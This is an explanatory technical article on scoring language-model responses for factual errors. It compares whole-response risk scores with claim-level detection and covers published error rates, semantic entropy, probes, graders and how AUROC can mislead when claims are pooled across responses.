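# Whole-response risk scores and claim-level error detection in language model pipelines

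## Responses, claims and error rates

A long reply from a language model often contains many true statements and one or two false ones. A system built around the model can give the whole reply a *response-level risk score*, which estimates how likely the reply is to contain an error or how much of it is wrong, and use that score to decide whether the user should see the reply. Alternatively, the system can look for the particular statements that are wrong. A score for a single statement is called a *claim-level score*.

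A *response* is the complete text that a model returns to one request, and a *claim* is one factual statement in a response that a reader could judge true or false by itself. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Grethe Molbech, an invented botanist, and gets this response:

> Grethe Molbech was a botanist who grew up in Aarhus. She studied at the University of Copenhagen, wrote her doctoral thesis on Arctic mosses and later taught at the same university. She led an expedition to Greenland that set out in 1953. She described fourteen new species of moss, wrote a field guide to the mosses of Denmark and died in Copenhagen.

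It makes ten claims:

1. Molbech was a botanist.
2. She grew up in Aarhus.
3. She studied at the University of Copenhagen.
4. Her doctoral thesis was on Arctic mosses.
5. She taught at the University of Copenhagen.
6. She led an expedition to Greenland.
7. The expedition set out in 1953.
8. She described fourteen new species of moss.
9. She wrote a field guide to the mosses of Denmark.
10. She died in Copenhagen.

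Only claim 7 is wrong. The expedition set out in 1951. The error sits in a *span*, a continuous stretch of words, which here is just "1953". *Localisation* means identifying which claims or spans are wrong. A checker that marked the whole sentence about Greenland would catch the bad date, but it would also cast doubt on claim 6, which is true. (Real responses rarely come apart into claims as neatly as this one.)

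Whether claim 7 counts as an error depends on the standard. *Factuality* is agreement with real-world facts, and by that standard the date is wrong. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the documents or data that the system supplied to the model. If the chatbot was working from an old obituary that gave 1953, claim 7 is faithful but false. If the obituary never mentions Aarhus, claim 2 is unfaithful even though it is true. Developers use the word *hallucination* loosely for both kinds of error. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mostly uses it for factual errors.

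A reliability pipeline is the set of components around a model meant to keep such errors from reaching the user. It usually starts with a score, for the response or for each claim. A *gate*, which is a rule such as "show the response if its risk is under 0.2", turns the score into a decision. A response that fails the gate may go to a check that uses more resources, which is called *escalation*. The check often involves *retrieval*, a search of the web or a document collection for text that bears on a claim. If the check finds an error, the system can repair the claim by deleting, softening or correcting it. Otherwise it needs a *fallback*, such as answering again with search results in hand, asking a person, or declining to answer. Without a further check, a gate can only let Molbech's wrong date through or hold back nine true claims along with it. Over many requests, *coverage* is the share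 of requests the system answers, and *accepted risk* is the share of accepted responses that are wrong.

### Measuring a checker

Ten biographies like Molbech's might contain 100 claims in total, 10 of them wrong. If a checker flags 12 claims and 8 of those are wrong, its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Its *recall*, the share of wrong claims that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a checker that never flags anything is 90% accurate but has a recall of zero.

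Precision and recall both depend on the checker's cutoff for flagging an item. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses no single cutoff and measures only how well the scores separate wrong items from right ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Suppose a checker gives claim 7, the only wrong claim of ten, a risk of 0.40, gives claim 8 (the fourteen species) 0.55, and gives every other claim less than 0.40. Claim 7 scores higher than eight of the nine right claims, so the AUROC is 8/9, about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. Researchers also compute AUROC over whole responses, pairing wrong responses with right ones, but a good result there does not show that the scores separate wrong claims from right ones.

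A checker with a high AUROC can still have poor precision when errors are rare. At a given threshold, it might flag 80% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones. If ten claims in a hundred are wrong, it raises 8 correct flags and 9 false alarms, so about half its flags are correct. If ten in a thousand are wrong, it raises 8 correct flags and 99 false alarms, and precision drops to about 7%. As models make fewer errors, the same checker therefore raises more false alarms for each error it catches, even though its AUROC hasn't changed.

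AUROC is also unaffected by the size of the scores. Halving every score would keep their order and therefore the AUROC, but a stated risk of 10% would then mean something else. *Calibration* means fitting scores or thresholds on labelled examples so that stated risks match observed error rates. If a checker gives 200 claims a risk of 0.05, about 10 should be wrong. If people check the claims and find 30 wrong, the observed error rate is 0.15, and calibration would raise the stated risk from 0.05 to 0.15. A well-calibrated score may still not help find errors. A checker that gives each of the hundred claims a risk of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated on that set but has an AUROC of 0.5.

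### What published error rates count

The Molbech response has an error rate of 10% by claim and 100% by response. Over many responses, the gap between the two rates depends on how the errors are distributed. If a hundred responses make ten claims each and fifty of those claims are wrong, the error rate by claim is 5%. The error rate by response is 50% if the errors are in fifty different responses, but only 5% if they are all in five responses where every claim is wrong.

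OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that came out with the GPT-5 models in August 2025, has both kinds of rate. OpenAI ran its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, and had another language model with web access grade the answers. These are OpenAI's results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
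|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two "thinking" models in the table, gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor o3, reason at length before answering, while the other two answer quickly. All four are now old, but their figures are still instructive because the two percentages look alike and measure different things. The claim rate counts claims with minor or major errors, while the response rate counts only responses with a major error. So the 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking is the share of its responses that contained a major error, not the share that contained any error.

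The last column allows a rough estimate of how far off that reading would be. If every claim is either correct or incorrect, 7.2 correct claims per response and a 4.5% error rate imply about 7.5 claims per response, and therefore about 34 incorrect claims per hundred responses. Only about five of those hundred responses contain a major error. The remaining errors are either minor or concentrated in the same few responses, and the table does not show which, so the share of responses with any error could be anywhere from about 5% to 34%. For o3, the same calculation gives about 112 incorrect claims per hundred responses, with 22 responses containing a major error.

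The choice of error rate also changes how large an improvement looks. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the claim-level error rate fell by 65% and the response-level error rate by 78%.

The reliability of the absolute error rates depends on the grader. When people independently judged claims that the grader had extracted, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the humans did. This is somewhat reassuring, but a 25% disagreement rate is large next to a 4.5% error rate. The difference between two models' error rates under the same grader is more reliable than either rate alone, provided the grader isn't biased toward one of the models.

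The error rate also depends on the prompts and tools. OpenAI also tested the models on FActScore, a benchmark that asks for biographies of notable people. o3 graded the responses by listing the claims in each, checking them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, and marking each claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI found 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims wrong with browsing on and 3.7% with it off. For o3, the rates were 5.7% and 24.2%. A claim-level "hallucination rate" for gpt-5-thinking could therefore be 1.0%, 3.7% or 4.5%, all from the same release.

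The choice of denominator also matters when models may decline to answer, because errors can be divided by all questions or only by those answered. SimpleQA is a set of factual questions with short answers, so each response amounts to roughly one claim. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, while the older o4-mini got 24% right and had a hallucination rate of 75%. The newer model got no more questions right, but it answered only about 48% of them (its coverage), while o4-mini answered almost all. Of the questions they answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 54% wrong and o4-mini got 76% wrong. The newer model does better on both measures, but the improvement looks much larger when errors are divided by all questions.

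Some benchmarks use yet another denominator. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same questions. They would be consistent if the 86% were a share of only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. In that case, the model answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly and declined to answer about 6%.

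### Later OpenAI figures

OpenAI kept publishing error rates after GPT-5, but it changed what it counted and which prompts it used. In December 2025, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gave only response-level figures. With search, 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers were free of errors, up from 91.2% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Without search, 88.0% were, up from 87.3%. OpenAI advertised the improvement with search as 30% fewer responses with errors, and added that claim-level rates are far lower because most responses contain many claims. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports both claim-level and response-level rates on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, again counting only major errors at the response level. In it, OpenAI more modestly described the new model as level with its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing on, it found that under 1% of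 claims were wrong in five subject areas, including law, tax and current news.

In the next releases, error rates fell more for individual claims than for whole responses. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, while its responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. The gap widened in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reported that individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. For example, twenty claims with a 5% error rate contain one error on average, the same as ten claims with a 10% error rate. The lower rate makes each statement more trustworthy, but it helps little if a user needs the whole answer to be right.

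OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reported both rates on three sets of difficult prompts. The first set came from fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, the second from conversations that users had flagged for errors, and the third consisted of hard medical, legal and financial questions. The response-level rate now counted any factual error, which alone makes it not comparable with the 4.8% of August 2025, and the prompts were also harder.

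The newest card with both rates appears to be OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which uses the same three sets. OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three, compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut them by over 60% on the high-stakes questions and about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI warned that the underlying rates do not reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use, because it chose the prompts for their difficulty. The reductions are good evidence of progress on hard cases, but they do not replace the 2025 production figures.

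Meanwhile, the cards for OpenAI's flagship releases had dropped the claim-level rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) both use conversations that users had flagged, and measure whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the specific error the user reported. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The measure of repeated errors concerns a particular claim that a user has identified, but it leaves out every error that nobody reported.

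## How a risk score for a whole response is computed

The error rates above come from graders that checked finished responses, often with a web browser. A system deciding whether to show a user a new response needs an estimate faster and with fewer resources, so most scoring methods don't use search. They rely on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, its answers when asked the same question again, the activity inside its network, or a model's assessment of the finished text.

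### Token probabilities

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. At every step it gives each possible next token a probability. The cheapest risk score combines the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the response. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole response, but each extra token shrinks the product, so a long answer looks doubtful just because it is long. *Length normalisation* is meant to fix this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities instead. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $L$ tokens, the normalised probability is

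$$\bar{P}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right)$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. The result lies between 0 and 1, and one minus the result can serve as the risk score. Perplexity, a more familiar measure, is 1 divided by the normalised probability, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues explain in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025).

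The calculation takes very little computation, but it requires token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, as Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. The score is also ambiguous, because a low probability can result from uncertainty about a date or only from there being several ways to phrase the sentence.

Normalisation does not fully remove the effect of length either. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, falls as its outputs get longer, which makes longer texts look safer. In translation, quality hardly depended on length, so this effect is pure bias. They remove it by fitting a straight line to the scores against length and subtracting the line's prediction from each score. The right correction depends on the task,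 however, because in maths problems longer solutions were wrong more often. *TokUR* (2025) reports that on such problems normalisation lowered the AUROC of a probability score, and that length alone was a competitive signal of error.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and compare the answers. The answers should vary when the model lacks reliable information, but at a low randomness setting they may agree even then. The simplest agreement score is the share of extra answers that match the original exactly, which counts "1953" and "in 1953" as a disagreement. Word-overlap scores only reduce this problem, so many methods use an *entailment model*, which judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. In Bouchard and Chauhan's version, the entailment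 model estimates the probability that each extra answer contradicts the original, and the score is one minus the average of these probabilities.

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, presented it as a way to detect some kinds of hallucination. An entailment model compares the answers in pairs, often with the question attached so that a bare "1953" has a clear meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

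$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

The score is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and reaches its maximum, $\log k$, when all $k$ answers have different meanings. Dividing by $\log k$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. When token probabilities are available, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, weight each answer by its probability instead of counting all answers equally.

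Suppose a system prompts a model ten times with the question "When did Grethe Molbech's expedition to Greenland set out?" Seven answers give 1953, two give 1951 and one gives 1949, and the wording varies.

| Group | Answers | $p_c$ | $-p_c \log p_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 1951 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1949 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.80. The maximum for ten answers is about 2.30, so the normalised score is 0.35.

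This entropy score describes the question rather than any particular answer, so it is the same whichever year the system shows the user. It would also be the same if the counts were reversed, with seven answers giving the correct year, 1951, and two giving 1953. An exact-match score does depend on the answer shown. If differences in wording are ignored, 1953 agrees with six of the other nine answers and 1951 with only one, so the wrong year gets the better score.

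### Probes and graders

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, often the one for the last token of the response, and outputs a probability that the response is wrong. Using a probe requires training it on responses that someone has labelled right or wrong, and it requires access to the model's activations, which outside developers do not have for most commercial models. The model does not have to generate extra answers. When Kang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, a probe called SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for semantic entropy.

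A *grader* is a language model that receives the question and the finished answer and returns a verdict, such as a confidence from 0 to 100 or a label of "correct", "uncertain" or "incorrect". The system converts these labels to 1, 0.5 and 0. The grader can be the model that wrote the answer or a different one. In a variant called P(True), the system prompts the grader to judge whether the answer is true and uses the probability that the grader assigns to the token "True".

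Without search, a grader can use only what it learned in training, so it may well approve a false statement it would have written itself. Bouchard and Chauhan found that graders did consistently worse than agreement and token-probability scores on question-answering benchmarks, although the ranking of individual scores varied a lot between datasets. In Kang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 on trivia but only 0.65 on school maths. Both studies predate the current generation of models, which may be better graders.

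### What the scores estimate

A score can estimate either the chance that a response contains any error or the expected share of its claims that are wrong, and the gap between the two grows with length. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected share stays at 5%, but the chance of at least one error is 40% for ten claims and 87% for forty. A score can do well against one target and badly against the other, and researchers test against both. Bouchard and Chauhan try to predict whether a response contains anything nonfactual, while *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures how closely scores track the share of correct claims.

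A probe's training labels and a grader's instructions determine what each one estimates, so developers can have either estimate the chance of any error or the share of errors. Token probability and semantic entropy measure only the model's uncertainty about its wording or its answer. Developers can calibrate these measures on labelled responses to estimate error, but uncertainty is only loosely related to error. Entropy can be high without any error when a question has several good answers, and it can be zero when the model has firmly learned a falsehood.

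### Why long answers are harder

Most tokens in a biography carry no factual content, and they outweigh the few that do. Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 0.95 except a wrong year, which gets 0.05. In a five-token answer, the normalised probability is 0.53, which is a clear warning. In a hundred-token biography, it is 0.92, compared with 0.95 if the model had been equally sure of the year. The choice of phrasing can easily change the average by more than this 0.03 difference.

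Measuring agreement between responses raises a different problem, because correct responses can contain different facts. One biography of Molbech might cover her studies and thesis, and another her expedition and field guide. Both could be correct, yet neither would entail the other. A strict entailment test would put ten such biographies in ten groups, giving the maximum entropy. Looser comparisons can make the opposite error. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual similarity measures rate all pairs of long responses as highly similar. A test for contradictions does not penalize biographies for selecting different facts, but it also fails to flag inventions. If only one biography in ten says that Molbech described fourteen new species, the other nine do not contradict it, even though their silence is some reason for doubt.

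Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 methods and called a single score for a long response "impractical and undesirable". They split long responses into claims and adapted the methods to score each one, but the methods still did noticeably worse than on short trivia answers. In Kang and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.80 on trivia to 0.68 on biographies, and that of SAPLMA fell from 0.85 to 0.65. The biography figures also appear to be for separate claims, so they don't include the swamping that affects a score for the whole text. Neither study isolates the effect of length, because the long answers also covered different subjects.

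Results for whole biographies vary widely between methods and models. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 tests on three open models, the correlation between uncertainty and factuality ranged from −0.17 to −0.29 for sequence probability and from −0.51 to −0.59 for semantic entropy, where −1 would be perfect. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues found in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) that normalised token probability had a correlation with factuality of about 0.5 for two GPT models but only 0.03 for two Gemini models.

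*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, reports that token-level scores did worse on long answers, where methods that compare meanings did best, with an AUROC of up to 0.74. The top method measures how similar answers are instead of sorting them into separate groups, which may be why it handles partly overlapping answers better. The study also found that models often gave the same short answer repeatedly, even when sampled with a lot of randomness, which pushed semantic entropy towards zero.

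### Errors that the model repeats

A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so low entropy doesn't show that the answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, which are arbitrary wrong answers that tend to change from one attempt to the next. Farquhar said in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024) that the method would not catch consistent mistakes. A model might make such mistakes because its training data contained a common misconception or because its reasoning fails in the same way each time.

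Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions from four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and drew 15 more answers to each question. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original, they counted the error as self-consistent. They then tested how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, using the two kinds of error separately. These are the ranges of AUROC across the four models and two sets of questions:

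| Score | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy does about as badly as guessing, or worse, on repeated errors because it gives them the lowest possible risk and gives some right answers a higher one. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probability could in principle help, since a model may repeat an answer while giving its tokens a low probability. Tan and colleagues' results suggest it does not help much. The probe held up best, but its range on repeated errors dropped to 0.69–0.79 when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other.

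Checking whether answers agree may miss a larger share of errors as models grow. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found much fewer errors that varied between answers in larger models, while errors repeated across answers stayed about as common or increased slightly. Today's leading models are probably far larger, and the trend may not extend to them.

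Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through a second model, trained another probe on that model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. The result is some reason to choose a different model as a grader too, although the experiment tested only probes.

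A model can repeat an error across long answers even when it is uncertain of the fact. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a whole biography to fit. Further biographies from the same model contained the same mistake and closely resembled the first. But when the researchers asked only about the person's profession in a separate session, the model gave inconsistent answers.

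## Why a single score cannot show which claim is wrong

Even if a scoring method had none of these weaknesses and gave the Molbech biography a perfectly calibrated risk of 0.3, that score would not show that the expedition date is wrong.

If the score estimates the chance of at least one error, and claim $i$ has an independent chance $q_i$ of being wrong, then the risk of the whole response is

$$R = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1 - q_i)$$

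The score $R$ is 0.3 if claim 7 has a risk of 0.3 and the other nine have none, if claim 2 carries all the risk instead, or if all ten claims have a risk of about 0.035. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so swapping the risks of any two claims leaves $R$ unchanged. If the score instead estimates the share of claims that are wrong, 0.3 means three wrong claims out of ten, which could be any of 120 combinations.

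Better calibration doesn't help, because it only replaces 0.3 with a more accurate single number. A reader who guesses that the date is wrong, because dates are easy to get wrong, is relying on the text and would make the same guess if the score were 0.1. Identifying the wrong claim requires information about individual claims, which the score has already combined into one number. Bouchard and colleagues make the same point about scores computed on whole responses, and Huang and Lane (2026) say in *SHAM-Bench* that response-level detection is useful for screening but can't identify where the errors are.

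### From claim risk to response risk

The formula is simpler when every claim has the same chance $p$ of being wrong. Each claim is then right with probability $1-p$. If errors are independent, all $n$ claims are right with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each claim independently has a probability $p = 0.02$ of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in a response with $n = 25$ claims is $1 - 0.98^{25}$, or about 40%. Responses in Bouchard and colleagues' tests had roughly that many claims. Working backwards from 40% gives the same 2% for every claim, which doesn't help identify which one is wrong.

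These responses contain an average of 0.5 wrong claims each, so the 40% that are flawed average about 1.3. Even a gate that held back every flawed response and no others would also hold back nearly 24 correct claims in each one.

Errors are rarely independent, though. If they cluster, the same 2% error rate by claim produces fewer flawed responses with more errors in each:

| How the errors are spread | Responses with an error | Wrong claims per flawed response |
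|---|---|---|
| Never two in one response | 50% | 1 |
| Independently | 40% | 1.3 |
| Only in a tenth of responses, where each claim has a 20% risk | 10% | 5 |
| Only in responses where every claim is wrong | 2% | 25 |

Clustering also affects how well a response score can substitute for a claim score. The substitution works perfectly in the bottom row, where every claim in a flawed response is wrong, but poorly in the top row, where 24 of the 25 claims in a flawed response are right.

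There is good evidence that errors cluster in some kinds of long answer. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks where a program can check every item of a long answer, such as multiplying matrices or writing out the complement of a DNA strand. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, later items were right only about half the time. Hard prompts alone could produce this pattern, so to rule that out, the researchers inserted or corrected errors in the models' partial answers on the DNA task and had the models write the next item again. Inserted errors made the next item less likely to be right, and this effect was larger than the improvement from corrections. Biographical facts are very different from DNA letters, but an early error seems to have led to later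 ones in a similar way when the model invented a whole life to fit a wrong profession.

### How averaging hides an error

Many response scores are averages. Suppose a system gives each of 25 claims a confidence, meaning an estimated chance of being right, and all 25 start at 0.95. If its confidence in one claim drops to 0.05, the mean falls by only $0.90/25 = 0.036$, to 0.914, even though the system has found strong evidence against that claim. With 100 claims, the mean would fall by only 0.009. A mean of 0.914 would also result if the confidence in each of the 25 claims fell by 0.036.

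Taking the minimum instead gives 0.05, which is clearly low, although Bouchard and colleagues found that the minimum tracks a response's overall factuality less well than the mean does. The system can also record which claim had the lowest score, but then it is using the claim scores to locate the error, and the response score only summarises them.

### A test that misleads

Claims in a risky response are riskier than average, so a developer might give each claim the score of its response. This can do surprisingly well in a test. For example, a test might contain 100 responses with ten claims each, where 50 responses have five wrong claims and 50 have none. A score that perfectly predicted the share of wrong claims would be 0.5 for each flawed response and 0 for each clean one. Every claim in a flawed response would then get 0.5, whether it was right or wrong, and every claim in a clean response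 would get 0.

All 250 wrong claims get 0.5. Of the 750 right claims, the 500 in clean responses get 0, and the 250 that appear alongside wrong claims get 0.5. Each wrong claim therefore scores higher than 500 right claims and ties with 250. The AUROC over all the claims together, or *pooled* AUROC, is

$$\frac{500 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 250}{750} \approx 0.83$$

Within any flawed response, all ten claims have the same score, so every comparison between them is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. An editor couldn't use the score to find the five claims that need correcting, even though it looks like a good claim-level detector.

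The pooled figure is so high because almost all the comparisons are between claims from different responses. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of comparison:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of wrong–right pairs in which both claims come from the same response. Each flawed response has $5 \times 5 = 25$ such pairs, which makes 1,250 of the 187,500 pairs, so $\lambda = 1/150$. If the within-response AUROC rose from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect) and the other comparisons stayed the same, the pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.003.

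Bulut derived the formula for repeated attempts at maths problems, where the group is a problem rather than a response. Several researchers had reported that a model's activations early in a solution predict whether it will get the answer right. Bulut reconstructed one of these results with a probe that used the first four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 with all problems pooled but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, so the probe had probably learned to distinguish hard problems from easy ones.

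*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this gap. The study tested four measures of token-level certainty on five models, using maths and science questions. For every model and measure, certainty was a better guide to which questions the model tended to get right than to which of its answers to the same question were right. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to guessing when used to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

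Amit and colleagues' results are closer to the problem of finding a wrong claim because they compared items within a single long answer. For many models, the within-answer AUROC (which they call *micro-AUROC*, as opposed to the pooled *macro-AUROC*) was between 0.45 and 0.7. Pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out, so pooled AUROC is a poor basis for choosing a detector.

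A test of localisation therefore has to compare right and wrong claims from the same response, then average the results over all the responses that contain both. Responses with no wrong claims drop out of this average, so the test also needs to count false alarms on them. Pooled AUROC is still useful for a system that applies one threshold to every claim, because that system needs scores that are comparable between responses, and within-response AUROC does not test that.

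Tests that use spans instead of claims also need to measure error detection and error location separately. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of errors in responses that draw on software tools, has one measure for whether a detector detects that a response contains any error and another for whether it flags the right words. Under the second measure, the overlap between the flagged span and the annotated one, divided by the total text the two cover, must exceed 0.75. This threshold is rather harsh, since flagging "in 1953" instead of "1953" in the Molbech biography would count as a miss.

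A detector can be much worse at locating wrong spans than at classifying whole texts. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) reports this gap for a detector based on a model's activations. Its best F1 score for spans, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.35. Its accuracy was 95–96%, but that is easy to achieve when most words are right.

### Unpacking a response score

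The best objection to this argument is that a developer could try to find out which parts of the text affected the score. The scorer processed the whole text, so the wrong date may be one of them.

One way is to delete each claim in turn and score the response again. Suppose the Molbech biography has a risk of 0.3, which falls to 0.1 without claim 7 and stays at 0.3 after any other deletion. If the score is the chance of at least one error and errors are independent, the formula for $R$ gives the risk of the deleted claim:

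$$q_i = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{1 - R_{-i}}$$

where $R_{-i}$ is the risk of the response without claim $i$. For claim 7 this is $1 - 0.7/0.9$, or about 0.22, and for the others it is zero.

Deleting each claim in turn and rescoring the response would locate the error, but it uses eleven scores instead of one, and it works only if the scorer responds to errors in the text. Semantic entropy would not change, because it doesn't depend on the particular response. With a score that averages over claims, the effect of a deletion may be smaller than the random variation between two runs. Deleting a claim can also make other sentences unclear. Without claim 6, which introduces the expedition, the sentence about its date makes no sense, and a grader might raise the risk score for that reason alone.

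*Attribution* methods estimate how much each word contributed to the score without deleting any text. *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* (2021) uses attribution to derive word scores from a model that predicts the quality of a translated sentence. This required no word-level labels for training, but the labels were needed to test whether the highest-scoring words were the mistranslated ones. Without that test, an attribution score measures only a word's influence on the scorer. For example, a correct but unusual surname could raise the predicted risk of a biography.

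Another option is to train a token detector using only labels for whole responses. This is a form of *multiple-instance learning*, in which each training example is a bag of items and only the bag has a label. Here each response is a bag and its tokens are the items. A flawed response should contain at least a few bad tokens, and a correct one should contain none.

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025) built a detector called HaMI on this principle in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*. A small network scores each token based on the language model's activations. HaMI then averages the scores of roughly the top tenth of tokens in the response. Training pushes this average up for flawed responses and down for correct ones, so the network has to learn which tokens distinguish them. On short answers from three models to four sets of questions, the response-level AUROC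 ranged from 0.77 to 0.90.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, tried a related method on long answers as well. Their network computes 256 features for each token and keeps only the highest value of each feature across all tokens. They compared this with averaging each feature over the tokens. On LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, keeping the maximum gave a higher AUROC in all six combinations of model and length limit. The gap was largest for Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, where the AUROC was 0.85 with the maximum and 0.73 with the average. These results fit the argument about dilution, but the labels came from another language model working without search, and two of the three models had fewer than 70 flawed responses for training at that limit.

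These are good response-level results, but they don't show that the high-scoring tokens are the wrong ones. The training labels reward any token that helps separate flawed responses from correct ones. If a model makes more mistakes about obscure people, a detector could do well by giving obscure names high scores. A token's activations also carry information about the text before it, so a token after the error can be as useful to the detector as the error itself. When Niu and colleagues used only the last token of each answer, the AUROC for one model on trivia questions was 0.890, compared with 0.897 when the detector chose the tokens. HaMI's training also penalises differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens, which tends to make the error even harder to locate.

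Niu and colleagues give examples in which the highest-scoring tokens fall on or near the answer, but they don't measure how often this happens. Fujikawa and Sato tested only response-level detection and leave locating errors within claims to future work. The detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) learns from token-level labels instead. A critic model produces these labels by marking the errors in each response several times, so the training data includes the errors' locations, though the critic may get some wrong.

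A scorer may contain information about where an error is, but extracting it requires further scores, attributions or activations, and produces a separate score for each claim or token. Whichever method they use, developers have to test those scores against labelled claims within responses.

### Errors that belong to the whole response

Claim-level scores can also miss problems, because a response can mislead without containing a false claim, most simply by leaving something out. Suppose the university had withdrawn Molbech's doctorate for fraud. A biography that omitted this could consist entirely of true claims, and a system that checked them one at a time would have nothing to flag. A grader with the question and the whole response might notice the omission if it knew about the fraud. Token probabilities and agreement between answers would probably not reveal the omission, especially if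 the model left out the fraud every time.

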